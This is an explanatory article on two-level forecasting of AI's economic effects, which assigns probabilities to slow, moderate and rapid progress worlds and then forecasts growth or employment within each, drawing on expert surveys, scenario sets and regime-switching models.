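# Two-level forecasting of AI: judging which world we are in, then forecasting within it

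## What two-level forecasting is and why it was proposed

Two-level forecasting is a method for predicting the effects of artificial intelligence when the pace of AI progress is uncertain. The forecaster first makes a world forecast, which assigns probabilities to a few possible futures, or worlds, such as slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The forecaster then makes an object forecast for each world, predicting an outcome such as economic growth or employment assuming that world. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, named the two levels in a 2026 essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily.

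In Murray's example, economic growth will be either 15% a year, in a world that AI has transformed, or 2% a year, in a world that it has not. A forecaster who cannot decide between the two might answer 8%, which is wrong in both worlds. A reader who sees only that number will picture a strong, orderly boom that the forecaster does not expect.

If the 8% forecast is a mean, we can calculate the probability it implies for the fast world. A mean is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of the fast world, then 15p + 2(1 − p) = 8, so 13p = 6 and p = 6/13, or about 46%. The forecaster therefore thinks a transformed economy is almost as likely as not, a remarkable belief that readers could not infer from the 8% alone.

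The median is the value that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. In this example it is 2%, because the slow world has the remaining 54% of the probability. If the probability of the fast world rises from 46% to 51%, the mean rises only from 8% to 8.6%, but the median rises from 2% to 15%. Surveys of experts mostly report medians, so their results can stay the same through a large change of opinion and then change sharply after a small one.

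A forecast keeps all its information when it is given as a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. In a more realistic version of the example, growth within each world would also be uncertain. Suppose growth in the slow world follows a bell curve around 2% with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 percentage point, and growth in the fast world follows one around 15% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Weighting each curve by the probability of its world and adding them together produces a mixture, which here has two peaks with little probability between them. Its mean is still 8%, its median is now about 3.5%, and the chance of growth between 6% and 10% is about 0.3%.

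The curve for one world gives conditional probabilities, which assume that world has arrived. The chance of growth above 10% is about 46% overall, but over 99% if the fast world has arrived. An unconditional forecast, such as the 8%, takes all the worlds into account.

The 8% mean is still useful for some purposes. It is the right number for an investor whose asset pays out in proportion to growth, or for a forecaster whose penalty is the square of the error. But it is of little use to a government deciding how many workers to retrain, because the two worlds require different decisions and a plan for 8% growth suits neither.

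### Why the middle might be empty

Murray argues that the real possibilities for AI are not spread evenly between 2% and 15%, and that the middle of that range is becoming less likely. If they were spread evenly, the example would have little practical importance.

His argument begins with capabilities, which he expects to become useful suddenly. For example, suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and an AI system's errors are independent of one another. If the system is 90% reliable on each step, it completes the whole job correctly only 35% of the time, and somebody has to check all of its work. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An improvement of nine points per step could therefore make a system that was hardly worth using very useful.

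Murray also thinks firms adopt the technology suddenly. Competition is one reason to expect this, since a firm that waits while its rivals cut their costs will lose business to them. If capabilities and adoption both move in jumps, the economy spends little time in between, and a middling outcome occurs only if the date being forecast falls in the middle of a jump. He therefore advises forecasters to judge first which world is coming and only then to forecast the object.

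A toy model shows how much the forecast depends on the speed of adoption. Suppose the change from slow to fast growth is equally likely to begin at any moment in the twenty years before the date being forecast. If the change takes two years, there is a 10% chance that the date falls during the change. If it takes fifteen years, the chance is 75%, and intermediate growth becomes likely enough to fill the gap between the slow-growth and fast-growth peaks in the forecast.

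Some evidence points to jumps in AI capabilities. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, a high benchmark score is only limited evidence that a model is useful, and even weaker evidence that people will use it.

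When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to explain their growth forecasts in writing for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many of the reasons amounted to objections to the idea that firms adopt AI suddenly. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the answers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, mentions the decades that passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the productivity gains that followed. Some economists pointed to sectors where human labour remains the bottleneck, and others to power plants and data centres, which take years to build however good the software is. The economists' growth rates for the different worlds were also much closer together than 2% and 15%, so the two peaks remain a hypothesis.

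Murray's argument depends mainly on how long the transition takes, and forecasters who agree entirely about what AI systems will be able to do can still disagree about that. A fair objection is that past technologies needed new factories and wiring, while firms can buy much of what AI offers over an internet connection they already have. The objection is weaker for robots, and wherever a firm must reorganise its work before the software helps, which was a large part of the delay with electricity.

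Murray had earlier taken a more drastic view in "O3 and the Death of Prediction", an essay he published in January 2025 after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The blog post *Beyond prediction* (2025) quotes passages in which he argues that people cannot predict how AI will evolve and should stop trying, and should prepare for advanced capabilities instead. In an interview, Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he dismisses "random predictions" about AI but sees a great need for detailed forecasts. Two-level forecasting fits the interview better than the essay. It keeps the distrust of single numbers and the emphasis on preparing, but it also uses probabilities.

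### Forerunners

Two-level forecasting combines two methods that predate the essay, scenario planning and forecasting tournaments. In scenario planning, which the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made famous in the 1970s, planners describe several whole futures in enough detail for managers to rehearse their decisions in each. They have usually refused to say how likely each future is. In the best-known forecasting tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, contestants gave probabilities for separate geopolitical questions, and the organisers scored the answers against events. Researchers called contestants who finished in the top 2% in a given year superforecasters, and Murray qualified as one in the third season of the Good Judgment Project. But tournament questions usually stand alone, so a probability for one event leaves open what else would be true in a world where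 it happens. In two-level forecasting, forecasters assign a probability to each whole future, then answer tournament-style questions within it.

### The economists' survey

Karger and his coauthors began collecting forecasts in this form in October 2025, before Murray's essay and for a different reason: they were concerned with disagreement about AI and the economy. They point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast about what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread through the economy. Public debate tends to mix three questions: whether capabilities will advance, what would happen to the economy if they did, and what governments should do about it.

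Murray's numbers show why this is a problem. One forecaster gives the fast world a 46% chance and expects 15% growth there. Another gives it a 90% chance and expects only 8.7% growth there. Both expect 2% growth in the slow world, so both report a mean of about 8%, even though they disagree about how likely the fast world is and how fast it would grow. A survey that collects only the unconditional forecast cannot reveal this disagreement, nor can it show why two people's unconditional forecasts differ.

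In the academic literature, too, sceptics and optimists disagree partly about which world to assume. Among the works that Karger and colleagues review, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Anton Korinek models an economy in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Korinek's economy already has artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the great majority of workers, and Acemoglu's does not. Averaging their estimates would give a figure that fits neither economy.

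The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The researchers wrote three scenarios, short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, and respondents gave the probability that each would best match reality. Respondents then forecast US economic growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who have or are seeking work), the concentration of wealth and several other quantities for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and under each scenario. For selected questions, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, the values they thought the outcome had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and of exceeding. They did this only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so the forecasts for slow and moderate progress have central estimates but no ranges.

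This took respondents about eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts received $100 an hour, and superforecasters received $60 an hour. Members of the public received $30 or $40 for the whole survey. There were also prizes for the best written reasoning.

The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria for inclusion. With a response rate that low, the people willing to spend a day on the survey may have been those with unusual views about AI. The economists who took part were younger than those invited, more often European, and less often published in the leading journals. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, for which the researchers had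 sought out Nobel laureates and similar figures. Still, 58% of the economists had at least 1,000 citations, so most were experienced researchers.

Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent. Most of the results changed little, although the forecasts of labour force participation changed more than the rest. This reweighting cannot correct for differences in interest between economists with the same experience on the same continent. The other groups' answers were not reweighted, so the results represent only the people who took part.

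### LEAP

The other main source of numbers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute also took part in the economists' survey, and several researchers worked on both, so neither is an independent check on the other's design.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The researchers send out a new survey of five or six questions roughly every month and plan to continue for at least three years. Because the same people come back, the researchers can repeat a question later and see who has changed their mind.

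A LEAP survey is a much smaller task than the economists' survey. Experts took a median of 44 minutes in the first three rounds. The incentives also differ, as LEAP experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward people for saying what they really believe. The experts who responded were somewhat unrepresentative. Of these, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave this group less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

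In February 2026 the institute gave the LEAP panel a shortened version of the economists' survey, covering the probabilities of the three scenarios and forecasts of growth, labour force participation and wealth inequality. The samples for the scenario question compare as follows.

| | Economists' survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2025 to end of February 2026 | 9 February to 2 March 2026 |
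| Economists | 69 | 54 |
| AI experts from industry and policy | 52 | 126 |
| Computer scientists | no separate group | 51 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55 |
| General public | 401 | 706 |

Economists make up 57% of the experts in the economists' survey and 23% of those in LEAP. A figure for "all experts" therefore averages over a different mix of people in each survey, so it is safer to compare the surveys group by group. The dates also affect the comparison, because some respondents to the economists' survey answered four months, a long time in AI, before anyone on the LEAP panel did.

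Murray writes that LEAP often asks conditional questions, but this is hard to see in the published results from the panel's first months. The opening round did ask for probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, which is a world forecast. But the main forecasts that Murphy and colleagues report from the first three rounds, such as those on electricity use and working hours, are unconditional, as are the published highlights of the fourth round, from late 2025. The institute was already testing conditional questions elsewhere. In August 2025, METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a pilot with the institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical test results. The group was too small for its forecasts to be strong evidence.

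Murray's description fits better from February 2026 onward. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a later round asked participants when the rapid scenario would arrive. The tenth round, in June and July 2026, extended conditional questions well beyond economics. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* presents forecasts of disease deaths, life expectancy and life satisfaction under different levels of AI progress by 2030.

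### The steps of the method

In full, two-level forecasting goes as follows:

1. Divide the possible futures into a few worlds that do not overlap, with a date and a rule for deciding which one came true.
2. Give each world a probability.
3. Forecast the quantity of interest inside each world, with a range as well as a central estimate.
4. Combine the forecasts into a mixture, compare it with the unconditional forecast, and score both levels once the outcome is known.
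5. Test whether the quantity differs enough from world to world to justify the split.
6. Watch for early signs of which world is arriving, which Murray calls Key World Indicators, and revise the probabilities.
7. Make plans that take account of each world separately.

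## Dividing the future into worlds that do not overlap

A set of worlds works for forecasting only if every possible future belongs to exactly one of them. Mathematicians call such a set a partition. The forecaster also needs a date, a rule for deciding which world came true, few enough worlds to think about carefully, and worlds that differ in the quantity being forecast.

An example shows what goes wrong without these conditions. Suppose a forecaster is predicting US economic growth in 2030 and thinks two developments would affect it: AI taking over most office work, and robots becoming common in factories and homes. The forecaster gives a 20% chance to the office change alone, 10% to the robots alone, 10% to both and 60% to neither. Growth would be 2% with neither development, 4% with one and 8% with both. The mean forecast is therefore 3.2%.

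If the forecaster instead names three worlds, "office AI", "robots" and "neither", a future with both developments belongs to two of them. The probabilities become 30%, 20% and 60%, which add up to 110%, and the mean rises to 4% because it counts that future, where the forecast is 8%, twice. If the forecaster forgets that future and scales up the probabilities of the others to total 100%, the mean falls to 2.7%. That omission is harder to notice than the overlap because the probabilities add up correctly.

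A world has no definite probability unless its description includes a date. Someone who thinks AI has a 7% chance each year of taking over most office work should give that world a 30% probability within five years and 77% within twenty. Two people who share this view could appear to disagree if one answers for five years and the other for twenty.

A vague rule for deciding which world we are in causes similar trouble. "Most office work" could mean most tasks or most working hours, and AI might do 60% of the tasks but 40% of the hours. A forecaster who gave that world a 90% chance would look very good if we counted tasks and very bad if we counted hours. It would also be unclear which growth forecast to compare with the actual figure.

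Forecasters who try to account for every uncertainty soon have too many worlds. Two yes-or-no questions produce four worlds, but ten produce 1,024, with an average probability of about 0.1% each. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance, and making a careful growth forecast for every world would take too long.

A partition can meet all these conditions and still be useless. For example, it is easy to check whether the company with the best AI model in 2030 has its headquarters in San Francisco. But if growth would be 3.2% either way, splitting the forecast on that question doubles the work without improving the growth forecast.

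### What to divide by

Researchers who study AI's economic effects have often divided the future by what AI systems will be able to do. Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report* describes a conference in Boston in October 2024 where 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters worked from three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Karger and colleagues also used capability scenarios in their survey of economists. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use.

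This choice has the advantage of leaving the economic question open. Respondents assume that AI systems can do certain things, then judge how many firms will use them and what the effects will be. The disadvantage is that one world can include very different economies. Two of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assume that AI progress slows. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and the economy hardly benefits. In "Open Frontier", many adopt it, the economy grows somewhat faster and a considerable number of workers lose their jobs.

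Dividing by the speed of progress is almost the same as dividing by capability, except that speed depends on a starting point, which can go out of date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes a scenario called "Progress Stalls", in which the best AI systems of 2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert about four hours. The paper came out in February 2026 and used information up to October 2025. By that February, the best systems could already handle tasks of about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. If a partition states a level of capability and a date, forecasters don't have to decide what counts as "slow".

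Adoption is more directly tied than capability to the effects that most people care about, so worlds defined by adoption should differ more in growth and employment. But adoption is hard to measure, because a firm whose staff ask a chatbot one question a week and a firm that has handed its accounts to AI may both count as adopters. Adoption also depends on the economy. Firms may put off new projects in a recession, so a forecaster who assumes wide adoption is partly assuming a healthy economy.

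Economic outcomes have the best data, since governments publish growth and employment figures on a fixed timetable, but some of these outcomes respond slowly. As Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* points out, the economists in the survey expected unemployment to differ little between the scenarios and labour force participation to change over decades. A central bank that relied on those figures would learn which world it was in long after it had to act. Workers' share of national income would be a faster guide, as the economists expected it to fall several points further by 2030 under rapid progress than under slow.

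### The circularity trap

Defining worlds by economic outcomes causes a more serious problem if the forecaster also wants to predict those outcomes. Suppose the "fast" world is the one in which growth exceeds 8%. The growth forecast for that world must then be above 8%, whatever the forecaster believes about AI. Nearly all the information is in the probability assigned to that world, and the forecast within it adds only how far above 8% growth would be.

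The split also no longer shows why people disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects highly capable AI systems that firms adopt slowly, while another expects mediocre systems that firms adopt at once. Both might give the fast world a 5% chance and forecast the same growth in each world. If the worlds were defined by capabilities instead, the first forecaster would give the capable world a high probability and predict little extra growth there, while the second would give it a low probability and predict much more extra growth.

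If Murray's "transformative" world is defined as one where the economy grows extremely fast, its 15% growth is part of the definition and not a forecast. To avoid this, he needs to define his two worlds by describing AI without mentioning growth.

The trap can also be less obvious. AI Pathways was a 2023 project by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. For its participants, transformative AI meant AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, the question of how much the economy would grow after transformative AI arrives is partly about what the definition means.

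*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers one solution. It defines three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change) by their assumptions about AI and the labour market, including the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them. An economic model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment from these assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year.

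This 15% is a result of the model rather than a definition, so a critic might accept the assumptions about AI and still reject it, for example because the model assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another or because it leaves out business cycles. The date also matters. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the same worlds with a deadline at the end of 2027 would hardly differ in growth.

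Whether the trap arises depends on both how the worlds are defined and what is being forecast. Worlds based on GDP growth would be reasonable for forecasting life satisfaction, because it is far from obvious how much happier people would be in a richer country.

### One measurement or a whole story

A world can be defined by a single condition, such as a test score above some level, or by a story that combines many features. A single condition is easier to check, but forecasters will fill in the other details differently unless a story gives them a shared picture of the world.

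The real future will rarely match a story exactly. The scenarios in the economists' survey cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. If progress in each of these five areas could be slow, moderate or rapid, there would be 243 possible combinations, and only three would match a scenario in every area. The survey therefore uses a best-match rule, and respondents choose the scenario that fits best on balance. This rule covers every possible future, but somebody has to judge which features matter most.

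Another way to fill the gaps is to add a world called "none of these". It can cover surprises that a list would miss, such as a war that stops the production of advanced chips. This works well when the other worlds are broad, but if they are detailed stories, "none of these" can end up with most of the probability. Suppose the story closest to reality has five features, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 33%, so "none of these" should get 67%. A growth forecast for that undescribed world would have to average over wars, financial crises and small departures from the stories.

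Forecasters must also choose how many worlds to use. Two worlds are easy to remember, and a yes-or-no definition guarantees that they neither overlap nor leave gaps. Two may be enough if Murray is right that intermediate futures are very unlikely. If he is wrong, those futures still have to be put in one of the two worlds, which makes the forecasts within that world less precise.

Korinek and colleagues' model includes a middle outcome, the substantial scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 1.6% in the modest scenario and 32% in the extreme one. The researchers also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, and putting the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario. This is weak evidence that the middle is likely, because the researchers give no probabilities for their scenarios and a median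 answer can be in the middle even when most people expect either a modest or an extreme effect.

Five worlds can describe intermediate futures better than three, but they take more work. The economists' survey used three and was already a full day's work. The number of worlds on a list can also influence the probabilities that people assign. Three is a common compromise, but it works only if the middle world has its own definition and is not just where people put futures they have not thought about.

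### Worlds that change over time

Progress might be slow until 2028 and rapid afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might instead advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A partition must include a world for each of these futures to fall into.

The simplest solution is to judge only the state of AI on the chosen date and ignore how it got there. This assigns every future to a world, but it can hide differences that matter. For example, suppose two economies start at the same size. One grows 2% a year for two years and then 6% a year for two years, while the other does the reverse. After four years their GDP is the same, but in the final year one is growing three times as fast as the other. Treating every path as a separate world would preserve this difference, but two possible growth rates over four years produce 16 paths.

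Economists have a more compact method for this kind of problem, the regime-switching model. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated an economy's growth rate as shifting occasionally between a few distinct states, or regimes. Researchers cannot see the regime directly, so they infer it from the growth figures. Hamilton applied the method to US output after the Second World War, found repeated shifts between positive and negative growth, and suggested using them to define recessions objectively.

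The simplest version has two regimes and a fixed probability of moving from one to the other. Suppose AI progress is slow today, has a 15% chance of becoming rapid at the start of each year, and stays rapid once it does. The chance that it is still slow after four years is 0.85⁴, or 52%, so the chance that it has become rapid is 48%.

This 48% chance of rapid progress applies to a question about the fourth year, but not to one about the whole period. The chance is 15% in the first year, 28% in the second, 39% in the third and 48% in the fourth, which averages 32%. If growth is 2% in slow years and 6% in rapid ones, the mean forecast is 3.9% for growth in the fourth year and 3.3% for average growth over the four years. A forecaster who used 48% for the whole period would overestimate average growth.

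The model can also allow for a return to slow progress. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) treats a permanent change as the special case in which the chance of going back is zero. Hamilton considers allowing a return more natural in many cases, since recessions and financial crises end and governments reverse their policies. If rapid progress in the AI example has a 10% chance each year of becoming slow again, the chance of being in the rapid regime in the fourth year is 41% instead of 48%.

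New data change these probabilities. The forecaster initially gave the rapid regime, where growth averages 6%, a probability of 15%, and the slow regime, where it averages 2%, a probability of 85%. Suppose annual growth varies around each average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and growth in the first year is 5%. That result is about 2.7 times as likely in the rapid regime as in the slow one. Multiplying the odds of 15 to 85 by 2.7 raises the probability of the rapid regime to about 32%. Slow progress is still more likely, because economies sometimes have good years even when progress is slow.

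With AI, the hard part is choosing the 15% yearly switching rate. Hamilton had decades of data with several recessions, and he notes that even such data often contain too few changes of regime to estimate complicated models, which is one reason most researchers use only two or three regimes. Nobody has data on past shifts to an economy that AI has transformed, so the switching rate has to come from judgement. Forecasters can still use the model to check that their answers are consistent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 15% chance of starting each year, but only a 20% chance of being under way in the fourth year, has made a mistake unless they think it would probably not last.

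### Published sets of worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds for the theory of computation, any of which might turn out to be ours. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak tried to do the same for AI in their 2023 blog post, *Five Worlds of AI*. The table compares their worlds with three other sets. None of the four publications gives probabilities for its worlds or a rule for deciding which one came true.

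| Set of worlds | Number | Date | Can a future belong to two worlds? | Is every future included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Worlds of AI | 5 | none | yes | no |
| AI Pathways | 4 | 2030 | no | no |
| OECD trajectories | 4 | 2030 | no | no |
| UK government scenarios | 5 | 2030 | yes | no |

Five Worlds of AI appears to divide the future into worlds that do not overlap, because it separates them with yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether AI progress stalls. If it does, the world is AI-Fizzle. If not, the next question is whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form. If it does, the world is Futurama when AI's effects are mostly good and AI-Dystopia when they are mostly bad. If it does not, the world is Singularia, where AI systems look after humanity, or Paperclipalypse, where they cause its extinction.

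Questions like these prevent overlap only when each has one correct answer. Whether AI's effects are good depends partly on a person's values, and Aaronson and Barak accepted that one future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it could be part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one felt about being a cyborg. Impagliazzo's worlds avoided this problem because they depended on mathematical statements that are either true or false. Aaronson and Barak did not aim to cover every possibility, and they thought humanity might move from one world to another.

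Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) later turned the worlds into a forecasting question by adding a date, 2050. Its 245 forecasters gave Futurama about 30% and AI-Dystopia about 26%. These two worlds, which together received more than half of the probability, rest on similar assumptions about technology and differ mainly in whether the results are good. Even if every forecaster agreed in 2050 about what had happened, they might disagree about which of the two worlds it was.

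Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has two markets on which AI world will come about, and both have weak rules for deciding the answer. The site's moderators will settle *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* by giving their opinions in 2150. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?* plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to the answer, so a trader can do well by guessing what other traders will think, whatever happens to AI. The two markets have shown probabilities of 7% and 30% for Paperclipalypse, but the weak rules make it hard to know how much of the gap reflects beliefs about extinction.

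The AI Pathways scenarios are tied to a date and do not overlap. They came from two uncertainties. The first was how suddenly AI would take off and how many powerful systems there would be, and the second was whether companies and countries would cooperate. In "The Pause Perdures", society keeps AI close to the level of GPT-4. In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls a single superintelligent system. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply. In "Crash on Takeoff", humanity is extinct by 2030.

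These scenarios leave out an ordinary possibility, in which companies compete, AI keeps improving and no catastrophe occurs by 2030. The workshop's forecasts suggest this is a large gap. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, so Crash on Takeoff could have a probability of at most about 2%. The organisers used the scenarios to find important developments and write questions about them, and did not intend anyone to assign the scenarios probabilities.

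Some of those questions were closer to a usable partition. One divided the future by whether the United States would restrict the interfaces through which software uses AI models. Metaculus reports a 7% chance of such a restriction by 2027. The estimated chance that AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around them was 67% with the restriction and 90% without it. These two worlds do not overlap, cover every possibility and lead to different forecasts. However, only five or six people answered each question on average, so the numbers are not strong evidence.

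The OECD scenarios are more detailed. Hobbs and colleagues describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In each future, they score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 meaning roughly human level. There are 5⁹, or nearly two million, possible sets of scores. Hobbs and colleagues list four main ones and eight variants, and state that the scenarios do not cover every plausible future.

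The scores could still provide a rule for deciding. Judges could score the AI systems of 2030, add up the differences from each scenario, and choose the scenario with the smallest total. In "Digital-Only AI", one of the paper's variants, AI systems are good at thinking but poor at vision and physical tasks. Their scores differ from "Progress Continues" by a total of three points and from "Progress Slows" by four, so the rule would choose Progress Continues. If judges scored creativity one point lower, the totals would be four and three, and the rule would choose Progress Slows, so even a precise rule can depend on a small judgement about how creative an AI system is.

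The UK government scenarios are the furthest from a partition. For the first edition, officials identified five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that were implausible or inconsistent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for testing policies, but it does not favour the most probable futures. The Government Office for Science also says the real future will include elements of each scenario. Its three broader levels of capability would be a better basis for forecasting. At the lowest, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks; at the next, it matches most humans at most cognitive tasks; and at the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

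### A partition based on one number

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete could provide a simple partition. METR measures this by how long the tasks take human experts, and reports the length at which an AI system succeeds half of the time. The worlds could depend on the highest figure that METR has published for any publicly available model by 31 December 2028:

- Slow: less than 100 hours.
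- Moderate: at least 100 hours but less than 1,000.
- Rapid: 1,000 hours or more.

If METR stopped publishing the figure, a panel chosen in advance would estimate it. Every future in which someone can still estimate it then belongs to exactly one world, and nobody has to judge whether AI progress feels rapid.

The cut-offs are set well away from where the current trend leads. The figure was about 12 hours in February 2026, and the OECD paper uses a trend in which it doubles every seven months. At that pace it would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2028, which is well inside the moderate world. The slow world would arrive if doubling took longer than about 11 months, and the rapid world if it took less than about five and a half. If a cut-off were at 350 hours instead, a small measurement error could change which world we judged to have come true.

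The date is 2028 because the measurement becomes impractical later. By mid-2030, the same trend would reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year. To measure performance on these directly, researchers would have to pay many experts to work for a year each. Even the 1,000-hour cut-off would be difficult and expensive to test.

The partition also leaves out much of what a story would contain, because it covers only software and abilities can develop at very different speeds. In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, AI systems can complete software tasks that take a human 24 days, but only two days' worth of work with a simulated robotic arm. A future with excellent programming systems and clumsy robots would count as rapid, just like one in which both were excellent. The difference would matter a great deal to someone forecasting factory employment, though perhaps not to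 someone forecasting the price of software. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, so the worlds might differ less in their economic effects than in the software tasks AI can complete.

Organisers could restore some of the detail by briefly describing what life would probably be like in each range, while still using only the number to decide which world had occurred. Forecasters would then have a shared picture to work from. But if the figure reached 1,000 hours and the robots in the description had not appeared, organisers would judge forecasts for the rapid world against a future the forecasters had not been asked to imagine.

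## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios tested against events

In the economists' survey, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI researchers, economists and policy experts meeting at the end of 2030 to choose which of the three scenarios best matches the world. The scenario that the most panellists choose counts as having come true. LEAP used the same scenarios, so any weakness in them affects both surveys.

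The scenarios are continuous prose, full of examples, which the table sorts by the survey's five dimensions. Agency means carrying out tasks independently.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature as well as a good PhD student and helps with editing and data, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve technologies such as solar cells, without revolutionising them | AI researchers do years of work in months or less and invent things like personalised cancer cures |
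| Problem-solving | AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and settles most customer complaints | AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and could replace almost a whole customer service team | AI is at least as good as every freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal and office administrator |
| Creativity | Decent short stories; novels that need heavy rewriting; songs as good as an ordinary commercial release | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing; songs as good as the best commercial releases | Novels and albums good enough to win the top prizes |
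| Agency | AI handles clear one-hour tasks like a competent assistant, and plans and books a family holiday | AI rearranges the holiday when flights are late, and runs business projects lasting several days | AI negotiates book and film deals and runs a publisher or film studio like a very good chief executive |
| Robotics | No car can drive everywhere a person can; robots slowly make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional help | Robotaxis can drive everywhere a person can; robots do those chores in any US home as well as most people | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road; robots do the chores in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

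The scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, so a capability counts as soon as any AI system has it. The system must usually be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living, and the computing must cost no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same amount of time.

The cost rule is ambiguous. Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour, and an AI system takes ten minutes to finish a job that would take the programmer eight hours. If "the same amount of time" means the programmer's eight hours, the computing can cost up to $480. If it means the AI system's ten minutes, the limit is $10, and it would be lower still for a faster system. The first reading is more sensible, but a panellist could defend either. The rule also covers only computing, so a household robot could count as inexpensive however much its hardware cost.

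### One scenario, five dimensions

The main difficulty is that each scenario combines five kinds of progress. A future with brilliant software and clumsy robots would fit none of the three scenarios, because the rapid one has superb robots, the slow one has mediocre software, and the moderate one has fairly good software and robots.

Panellists would still have to choose a scenario, and their choice would depend on how they compared the scenarios with reality. Suppose a panellist gives software and robots equal weight, and scores slow progress as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3. Software scores 3 and robots score 1. If the panellist counts exact matches, the slow and rapid scenarios tie with one each. If they take the average, they get 2, which points to the moderate scenario even though it matches neither software nor robots.

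The choice matters because forecasters use the scenarios to imagine the economy. Someone forecasting employment in the moderate world would assume that robotaxis can drive anywhere, while the best human programmers still have an advantage over AI. In the future with highly capable software and clumsy robots, taxi drivers' jobs would be fairly safe, but programmers' jobs would not. The forecast of total employment might still be right, but only because the errors about drivers and programmers cancelled out.

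The best-match rule lets each panellist decide how much weight each dimension deserves. In a separate question, survey respondents divided 100 points among the five dimensions according to which would have the greatest economic impact if it alone advanced. The organisers could have used the answers to set weights for the 2030 panel, which would have made the verdict more predictable. But the definition of each world would then have depended partly on beliefs about economic effects, which the organisers were trying to keep separate from beliefs about capabilities.

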